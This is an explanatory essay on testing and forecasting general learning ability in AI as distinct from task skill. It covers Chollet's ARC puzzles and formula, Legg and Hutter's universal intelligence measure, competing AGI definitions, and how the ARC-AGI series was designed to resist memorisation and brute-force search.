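# Testing and forecasting general learning ability in AI, as distinct from skill at particular tasks

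## What separates learning ability from skill at a task

Most tests of artificial intelligence measure skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. Learning ability, or learning efficiency, is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. In people, the two are linked closely enough that an examiner can usually infer one from the other, but in machines that inference is unreliable. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its account of AI testing on this difference and introduces the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure learning.

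### One puzzle and two ways to pass it

An ARC puzzle consists of small coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few solved examples, usually three to five, each pairing an input grid with its output grid, and then has to produce the output for a new input grid. In one of Chollet's puzzles, the input grids contain scattered shapes, some of them repeated, and the output is always the shape that appears most often. Nobody states this rule, but a person can infer it by comparing the examples, then count the shapes in the last grid and draw the most common one. Every cell of the answer must have the right colour and position, according to the format guide from ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests.

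Suppose two programs each take a test of 100 such puzzles and each solve 85. The first program looks up its answers in a table. Its author got the test beforehand, solved 85 puzzles by hand and stored each answer under its input grid. The second program had no prior exposure to the puzzles. For the puzzle with the shapes, it tries candidate rules against the three examples. "Keep the largest shape" works on the first example but fails on the second, and "keep the blue shape" fails on the first. "Keep the shape that appears most often" works on all three, so the program applies that rule to the last grid. Both programs print the same answer, and the score depends only on the answers.

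A puzzle that nobody had seen when the programs were written would distinguish the two, because the table would have no entry for it, while the second program would be about as likely to solve it as an old one. Recolouring even one cell of an old puzzle makes an exact lookup fail.

Chollet describes a table that is harder to detect. It matches each new input to the most similar stored one and returns that one's answer, so recolouring a cell doesn't break it. He argues that with enough stored cases, such a table could "solve" any task for which unlimited examples can be generated, including any video game. Adding cases leaves fewer gaps between them, but it never improves the table's tolerance for unfamiliar inputs, which is set by a fixed rule for judging similarity.

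### Buying skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers, used to compare systems. Its makers commonly split the problems into a training set, which developers may use to prepare a system, and a test set, which they keep back for scoring. If the test set stays secret, developers can't simply store its answers in a table. The split does much less to limit the effects of priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it meets a task, and experience, the data or practice it gets on that task or similar ones. Chollet says that with enough of either, developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like without making it any better at learning.

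Chollet's example of skill that comes from priors is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its engineers programmed it to search through possible moves and replies, assume that the opponent would always choose the most damaging reply, and pick the best move on that assumption. Researchers learned how to build a chess computer, he says, but neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

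Many people had expected more because they wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way humans do. The psychologist and computing pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true for human players.

An old complaint about this sort of argument is that whenever a machine does something clever, critics decide it wasn't thinking after all. The writer Pamela McCorduck called this the AI effect. Chollet answers that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because the general ability was its engineers'. This answer seems right only if the critic also says in advance what performance would count as evidence of intelligence, which Chollet attempted to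 do with ARC.

[Correction: the second-to-last sentence above should read "That answer holds only if the critic also names, ahead of time, a performance that would count."]

Skill can also come from extensive practice. OpenAI trained Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play, and Five beat top human players at a reduced version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet takes this as a sign that Five's skill covered little beyond the situations it had practised.

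### How far a skill stretches

Generalisation means handling cases that differ from those the system or its makers prepared for. Chollet sorts it into four levels. A tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible board is at the lowest level, no generalisation, because it never meets a new board. The next level, local generalisation, covers new cases of a familiar kind. For example, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new photographs of cats and dogs.

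Broad generalisation covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019 his only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

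The developer's preparation matters as well as the system's. The lookup program had never run on the test puzzles before the test, but its developer had solved them. Chollet therefore asks for what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were stuck at the local level but allowed that later ones might do better, and to some degree they have. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have shown some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, but still need extensive knowledge of the field. Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, wants more than that from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder reports his view that "general"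 means solving any new task independently, and that training for a wide range of tasks doesn't qualify.

### A game without instructions

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing.

One of the public games, ls20, is a maze on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has four moves (up, down, left and right) and no instructions. By trying the moves, the player learns which block moves and that touching a certain object changes the shape of a key. The exit works only when the key has the right shape. A bar on the screen shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a preview version whose levels built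 on one another. The second level added items that refill the step counter, the third made the key's colour matter, and by the eighth the player could see only part of the board.

A developer can hand-code the solution to such a game. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote partial solutions to ls20 and one other game to find out what that involves, with a language model filling in the code. About 80% of the code was for perception. One function only counted the small purple cells near the top of the screen. That function is easy to write, but he supplied the knowledge that those cells are a step counter, stay in place and disappear over time.

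The ARC Prize Foundation has released software that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human play. The software is a working version of the table of stored answers. Replay works because, at least in the preview games that Rudakov and colleagues studied, the same action from the same state always has the same result. The foundation built the software as a demonstration, and it keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

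### Reading a change in scores

Systems in the ARC competitions have raised scores by different methods. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the hidden-set score reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 by combining test-time training with artificially generated practice puzzles. Hand-written operations are priors and generated puzzles are experience, while test-time training comes closer to learning on the spot. The scores alone don't measure how much each contributed.

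The same problem affects the large commercial models. The foundation believes that their scores on the first two tests rose partly because their training included, deliberately or not, huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its evidence is suggestive at best. One model used ARC's colour code in its written reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it, which shows familiarity with ARC but not how much that familiarity helped. The foundation also thinks reasoning models made a real advance, so that advance and training on similar puzzles may both have contributed to the higher scores.

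Comparing a system's scores on public and hidden problems can help separate learning ability from preparation, but the comparison needs care. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, reports that his system averaged 59.4% in a single pass through the public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 16.53 on the hidden ones. The drop should not be attributed entirely to preparation for the public games, because the two figures come from different scoring formulas and the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder.

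Low scores can also mislead, because some of what looks like weak learning on ARC-AGI-3 may be trouble reading the screen. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 moves. When the model received the screen as a raw table of numbers, it spent 200 to 300 moves and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed 6. He ran this only once, so the exact counts mean little, but a gap that size is hard to ignore. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and the same model cleared every level. The text versions left out some of the spatial reasoning, so they may have been easier.

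Skill at particular tasks still matters. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, consider performance on a specialised task a good measure for a system built to do that task. A company that wants software to sort its invoices has no reason to care whether that software could learn chess. Skill also matters when judging harm. A program that is good only at finding security flaws is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, so a poor result on a test of learning doesn't show that a system is safe.

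Forecasts depend on whether progress comes from learning ability or from priors and practice. If it comes from priors and practice, new abilities should arrive field by field, wherever somebody pays for the data and for a way to check the answers. A system that learned efficiently could move into fields nobody had prepared it for.

Prediction markets are one way to assign probabilities to such forecasts. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who gives the event a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents, and so expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. As traders with different estimates do this, the price settles where supply and demand balance, and a price of 62 cents can be read as a probability of roughly 62%.

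The contract pays out according to its exact wording. If that wording is "an AI system scores 85% on this puzzle test by December", the table of stored answers triggers the same payment as the program that works out the rules, and traders who expect the table to reach that score will pay more for the contract.

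## Defining what the test should measure

Before writing any tasks, a test designer has to decide what the score should measure, and researchers don't agree on this. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions of intelligence into one sentence, then turned it into a formula. Chollet proposed a different formula in 2019. A table of stored answers can score high under Legg and Hutter's formula but scores low under Chollet's.

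### Reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

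Their measure adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ is the agent's "universal intelligence". V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments that a computer could simulate. They also require that the total reward never exceed 1, which keeps V finite without a separate rule for discounting later rewards.

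K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

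The weights follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 fits the same four numbers. Legg and Hutter want agents to do well on average if they bet on simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights have a large effect on the total, since any single environment as complicated as an office job would add almost nothing to it.

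Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps statistics on which action led to reward after each observation, because that learner picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

So an agent's V is much lower if it is narrow, but no lower if it was prepared in advance, because V has no term for where the agent's knowledge came from. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct first move, 1/4 for a correct second move, 1/8 for a correct third and so on, and the correct move is always "up". An agent designed to know this scores 1. An agent that gets the first two moves wrong and then learns the pattern scores 1/4. Learning quickly does help, because a slow learner misses more reward, but an agent with nothing to learn does best.

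Legg and Hutter answer the objection that a gigantic look-up table could pass for intelligent by saying that they don't care how an agent works as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. That is a reasonable answer for a sum over infinitely many environments, which no finite table could cover. But a real test uses a finite sample, and a table only has to cover that sample. They suggest resetting the agent during one kind of test so that it can't learn the order of the environments, but this doesn't stop a developer who has seen the list from building a table for it.

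### Skill per unit of preparation

Chollet puts preparation in the denominator. For a chosen range of tasks, he defines a system's intelligence as:

the average over tasks of ω × θ × Σ [ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Chollet defines GD, P and E using the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's K. He measures each relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

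P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. It ranges from 0 to 1 and counts only knowledge relevant to the solution, so unrelated facts add almost nothing.

E, for experience, is the relevant and new information that the system receives during practice, added up over every step. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. If a fast learner needs ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one. E therefore has no fixed upper limit.

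GD is generalisation difficulty. Suppose you have the system as it was before training, plus the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing, again from 0 to 1. (Chollet's verbal definition describes the share that these two things explain, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the equation.)

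He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and assigns each new point the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the shortest solution that fit the training data also always passed the test, GD would be zero and the task would involve no generalisation.

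A curriculum, C, is one particular course of practice and feedback, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, the skill level the evaluator demands, so a system that reaches θ only half the time scores lower. The symbol ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching θ at that task. Chollet states that θ and ω are subjective.

Suppose two systems are certain to reach the threshold on a single task, with ω and θ both set to 1. For both systems, GD is 0.6 and priors are 0.2. System A needs experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2.0. System B needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. A test of skill alone would give them equal scores because they finish with the same skill.

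The example has to assume equal difficulty because GD depends on what the system knew at the start and on the practice it got. A developer who builds more of the solution into a system therefore both raises P and limits GD, which can't be much more than 1 − P. If P is 0.9, GD is at most about 0.1, and the score is at most about 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 even if the system needs no practice. The table of stored answers starts with the whole solution, so it scores zero. On Legg and Hutter's measure, building in more of the answer could only have raised the score.

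A designer who adopts Chollet's definition must compare systems that face the same tasks, start from similar knowledge and can reach the same skill threshold. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that threshold.

### Breadth of skill

Many people instead use "general intelligence" to mean being good at many things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list has ten components, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper scores two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

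| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
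| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Learning in Chollet's sense accounts for roughly 15 of the 100 points. Ten are for long-term memory storage and four are for induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples, as in an ARC puzzle. The last point is for adaptation, which the evaluator can test with a card-sorting game where the player has to infer the sorting rule from feedback. GPT-5 earned 2 of those 15 points and 57 points overall. Nine of the 57 were for general knowledge, which Chollet's formula would count against it wherever that knowledge was relevant to the task.

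*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

Legg and Hutter raised a more serious objection in 2007, arguing that human test batteries assume the test-taker isn't a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. This is a safe assumption about people but a poor one about computers. Hendrycks and colleagues protect their test in part by specifying abilities rather than a fixed list of questions, so evaluators can reword old questions or write new ones. New questions, like a secret test set, reveal memorised answers but not heavy training on each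 of the ten kinds of task. Such training hardly matters under the paper's definition, because a system trained that way would have the breadth the test is meant to measure.

Economic definitions are based on output instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* cites a popular one, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", and calls it a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, since developers can buy skill. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cruder version that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. This refutes the profit threshold but is a much weaker objection to the first definition, because no phone comes close to automating most economically valuable work. A designer can't test for the economic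 definition in a laboratory, because it requires evidence of machines replacing labour across an economy, and that evidence comes late.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, contrasts task-oriented evaluation, which scores a system on the tasks it exists to do, with ability-oriented evaluation, which describes the system by its cognitive abilities. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes from his later work the rule of thumb that specialised systems should be judged by tasks and general ones by abilities, because, it says, abilities bear more directly on how a system will behave outside controlled conditions.

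One of his own tests, the C-Test, illustrates how this might work. It asks for missing letters in sequences, each with a complexity value that a computer can calculate because the formula also takes running time into account. "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with g, since it interleaves one series that skips forward through the alphabet with another that runs backward. The difficulty of each item can therefore be calculated from theory before anyone takes the test. If a system succeeds up to complexity 12 and fails beyond it, the examiner learns more than they would from a percentage score on an arbitrary list of items. But the score wouldn't reveal whether a programmer had written the software specially for letter sequences, so measuring an ability instead of a task doesn't by itself show where the ability came from.

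### Objections to measuring learning

No program can calculate K for every string, nor can one calculate Chollet's three quantities in general, so the 0.6 and 0.2 in the worked example had to be invented. K also depends slightly on which idealised computer runs the programs, and changing the computer can reverse how Legg and Hutter's measure ranks two agents.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but defining "random" as "passes this list of checks" would be worse, because someone could then construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. A developer who trains for a published benchmark does much the same thing. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to make the definition practical. Chollet claims less for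 his formula. He accepts that many definitions may be valid and offers his as a guide for research and for building tests. That justifies using the formula as a guide, but it also means that nobody can calculate how closely an ARC score follows it.

Priors are the hardest part in practice. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying them would be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. ARC assumes what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, counting, simple geometry and agents with goals that people have at birth or acquire very early. Chollet says systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every large language model, but ARC Prize does test them.

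Only relevant knowledge counts towards P, so if the puzzles need nothing beyond core knowledge, it shouldn't matter much that a model has also absorbed chemistry and French. But this defence works only while the puzzles are unlike anything in the model's training, so it fails as soon as a company trains a model on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, and that most learning has no definite end. Chollet's formula doesn't need a constant rate, because it adds up experience until the system reaches a threshold. But the choice of threshold can determine which system counts as more efficient. Suppose one system solves 60% of new puzzles after 10 examples and never exceeds 70%, while another needs 50 examples to reach 60% but reaches 90% after 100. The first is more efficient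 at a threshold of 60%, and it can't reach a threshold of 90% at all. Chollet requires that every system be able to reach the threshold, which rules out the comparison at 90% and with it the evidence that the second system ends up far better.

The same work discusses whether the test should have systems learn from correct answers or by exploration. The ARC series has used both, providing solved examples in the original puzzles and requiring exploration in the games. A system could learn quickly one way and slowly the other, so there may be no single figure for "learning efficiency".

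Another objection is that the tasks favour humans. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species, and they wondered whether people would score much better on it than some machine-learning algorithms. Chollet answers that one can measure intelligence only over some range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range anyone can meaningfully approach at present. His answer seems right for a test that people will use to make decisions about machines.

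However, ARC favours people more than his answer requires. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and it follows the design principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way guarantees that AI will score below people when the test launches. The size of that initial gap is therefore weak evidence about learning in general, and how the gap changes afterwards is more informative.

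The last objection is that a system's effects on the world depend on its skill, however it acquired that skill. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that can no longer learn, because its parameters are frozen, but still answers every problem in some field correctly. By the paper's definition, the model is intelligent within that field, and the speed of acquiring skill is a separate dimension. Chollet's position is closer to this than it sounds, because he, like Bieger and colleagues, accepts performance as the right measure for a system with one fixed job. A machine can take a translator's work no matter how many sentences it needed in training, so a forecast about translators' jobs should be based on the machine's skill. A test of learning is needed when the forecast is about work that nobody has prepared the system to do.

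Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on skill acquisition or human ability tests, or under Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence of machines replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, and the systems have changed since, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the disagreement among them.

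Aguilera Briones also wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. Those questions apply to ARC Prize as much as to the AI companies, because ARC Prize defines AGI, builds the test, and describes ARC-AGI as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. Still, Chollet's definition is the most useful one available for the narrower task of distinguishing a system that learns from one that was prepared in advance, because it is the only one that counts preparation against a system.

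### Stand-ins that can be measured

A test designer who can't calculate generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) or experience (E) can still try to control them. Using tasks unlike anything the system or its developer has encountered keeps difficulty high and relevant priors low. Allowing only a small, fixed amount of practice, such as the few solved examples in an ARC puzzle, limits experience. Chollet also advises against tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will.

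The designer can also measure the resources a system uses to reach a given level of skill. Bieger and colleagues criticize most tests of intelligent systems for measuring performance at only one moment, which misses learning altogether. They would record, for instance, the training time, knowledge and other resources a system needs to reach a score of 0.9 on a new task. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reduces all such resources to one number, the number of moves a player makes to solve a game it has never seen. Moves are easy to count for both people and machines, but the count leaves out any computation a system does between moves.

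A cost figure can fill that gap. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's formula does not include cost, although he lists computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. Legg and Hutter argued against counting computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Cost also falls when chips get cheaper, even if systems learn in the same way, so it is most useful for comparing systems tested at about the same time. If one of them spends a thousand times as much as another for the same accuracy, it may be trying far more candidate answers, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

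## Writing tasks that are new to the system

A task can be new to a system because it is a new instance of a familiar type, such as a sudoku with a different arrangement of digits, or because it belongs to a type the system has never encountered. New instances are easy to make but also easy to prepare for, since one short program can solve every sudoku, including unpublished ones. A test of learning needs new types, which are much harder to supply because the organisers have to publish a format and a few examples, and developers can study both.

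The three ARC tests are successive attempts at this problem, each meant to mend faults in the one before.

### The rules behind the first puzzles

Chollet wanted to avoid a problem that arose when researchers gave human intelligence tests to machines. Psychologists assume that people don't practise for these tests, but a programmer can read the test before writing the program. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. He had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself and written the solution into the program, so in Chollet's view Evans had solved the test, not the program.

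ARC therefore limits the knowledge a puzzle can require, and Chollet published the full list under four headings. The first is objects, which are formed by cells that touch or share a colour. An object persists even if noise or another object covers part of it, and it can push or block others on contact. The second is goals, because some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful movement. The third is number, which covers counting, comparing and sorting quantities below about ten. The fourth is simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a boundary. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists haven't settled what people know from birth, so the list may be wrong in places.

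The tasks exclude everything that people learn from a culture, including words, pictures of real objects and facts about the world. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* calls this a "culture-fair" test. It is fair in the knowledge it requires, but a language model that receives the grid as a table of numbers has a different task from a person who sees coloured shapes.

Each puzzle also has its own rule, and people wrote most of the puzzles by hand. A program generated the C-Test's letter sequences, and Chollet considered this a weakness. Somebody had to write that program, so it is probably simple, and a developer who reconstructs it can solve every task it generates. Writing puzzles by hand avoids that shortcut but is slow. The first version had only 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet suspected that many of them overlapped in concept.

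He published 400 tasks for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Without such a check, a system might fail just because a puzzle was ambiguous or impossible.

These rules conflict, because a list of permitted knowledge makes the test fair but also shows developers what to build in. Chollet outlined how a developer could do this. They would write a small programming language whose basic commands express core knowledge, then have a computer search for a combination of commands that fits the solved examples. He thought that writing such a language would be hard and that success would be a real step towards general AI, but crude versions were enough to solve a large part of the test.

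### Mending the first version

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the hidden puzzles in the 2020 competition were solved by at least one team, and that the successful programs mostly used brute-force search. The test had looked robust because the winner solved only about 20% of the puzzles.

Many of the puzzles were vulnerable because their rules were short enough for a computer to find by trying combinations of operations. Suppose a developer writes 100 basic operations, such as "reflect the shape" or "make objects fall". If a puzzle's rule chains three of them, there are 100³, or a million, combinations, which a computer can easily try. If the rule chains six, there are a trillion. Many of the original puzzles needed only one high-level operation.

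The hidden tasks had also been in use for too long. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the tasks. For example, if a team adds an operation for diagonal reflections and its score rises from 20 to 21, it learns that one of the hidden tasks probably involves a diagonal reflection.

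ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and the solved examples but made the rules longer and more interdependent. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches it. In another, the position of each shape depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't place the fifth without working out the first four. In others, the context changes how a rule applies, or the examples give a symbol a meaning that holds only in that puzzle.

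Reviewers compared all the candidate puzzles and removed overlaps where a single program would probably have solved two of them. Newly written puzzles went mainly into the hidden sets. An evaluation puzzle qualified only if at least two members of the public solved it, and the designers matched the public and hidden sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point.

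It is unclear whether the longer rules weakened brute force in particular, because the new puzzles were harder for every kind of system. In results from May 2025, the 2020 winner's program scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, fell from 53% to 3%, a steeper drop in proportion. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores are also below 5%, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score that low as mostly noise.

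### Building games that need exploration

ARC-AGI-2 repeats a fault of the first version by giving the solver all the evidence it needs at the start, so that it only has to interpret it. Chollet had criticised this in 2019, because people usually solve real problems by forming a guess and testing it. He suggested letting the solver ask for new inputs, answer them and receive feedback until it was reliably right, then scoring it on how much feedback it had needed.

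ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not stating the goal. It consists of 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. Twenty-five are public. Another 55 are semi-private, so the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, with a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are private and are used in the competition. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It sees a grid with up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reactions don't help.

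*ARC-AGI-3* requires each game to have at least six levels, although its scoring formula assumes five. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game works. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with what the player has already learned. Designers may not simply repeat one mechanic on a bigger board. A player who passes the first level by luck will therefore get stuck soon afterwards.

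The ban on cultural knowledge became stricter. Games contain no digits, letters or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The foundation also keeps each game's working title secret, because a descriptive name could give away the goal, so the public sees only a four-character code.

To keep the games distinct, the foundation compares programs that solve them. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This check mainly filters out near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest possible solution to each game has 200 lines, for a total of 400. A program that solves both must have at least 200 lines, since it also solves each game alone, so the pair fails only if solving the second game requires no extra lines. Two games that share 150 of their 200 lines would need a joint program of about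 250 lines and would pass. Real solutions are rarely as short as possible, so the check may reject more pairs in practice.

Automated play shows whether a player could win by luck. In the longest runs, a program makes a million random moves and must not complete any level after the first. Other software maps the game as a network, with a point for each state and an arrow for each move, and estimates how often random play would win. Random play may win at most once in 10,000 attempts. It wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts, but the foundation accepts some lucky wins on opening levels.

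Methodical play is a more serious threat than luck. A program can record every state it has seen and keep trying moves it hasn't used yet, and the random checks are a poor measure of how well that works. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the two leading entries both explored as much of each game as they could. The winner, a network that learned to predict which moves would change the screen, scored 12.58% on the hidden games. The foundation's main defence is to score players by how few moves they need, which lowers the score for exhaustive exploration even when it succeeds.

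Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. Two out of ten is a low bar for "easy for humans", but it proves that the game is solvable. When a game failed, its designer could watch recordings to see where people had got stuck. The foundation tested 414 candidate games this way. Its developers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one.

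### Other supplies of new tasks

Few test designers can afford their own game studio, so several groups have looked for cheaper sources of new tasks. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed scoring agents over a whole class of games, as a practical counterpart to Legg and Hutter's measure.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes General Game Playing, which dates from 2005, and the later video-game platform GVGAI as ways to test one agent on many games without engineering it for each. GVGAI's games are all written in the same description language, and its competition tests agents on games they haven't seen. The rules of these games are therefore new to the entrants, but entrants can study the language in advance and write a general player for any game it can express.

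Procgen, a suite of games from 2020, uses a program to generate its levels. Chollet had criticised two earlier tests of this kind, CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, because their hidden levels came from the same generator as the practice levels. An agent trained on thousands of levels already knows the game when it meets a new one, so generating levels guarantees only new instances of the same game.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a test that changes the question the player has to answer about a world. The player first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no score. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when one of the world's rules changes, or reach a target arrangement. The player knows which kind of question is coming but not the details. Warrier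 and colleagues compare this to cooking in your own kitchen, which you know well enough to guess what is happening in a covered pot and to notice if the knives have moved.

A memorised winning routine helps little here, because there is nothing to win during exploration. The 43 worlds are less certain to be new to the system, because some resemble Atari games and one is based on Nim, an old strategy game. The designers keep some of the 129 problems private.

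AutumnBench also records how a player explores. In the human benchmark, players restarted every world at least once, often repeating much the same moves afterwards, whereas Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet didn't restart 31 of the 43 worlds at all. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use restarts to test their guesses, but they haven't shown that this is why people score higher.

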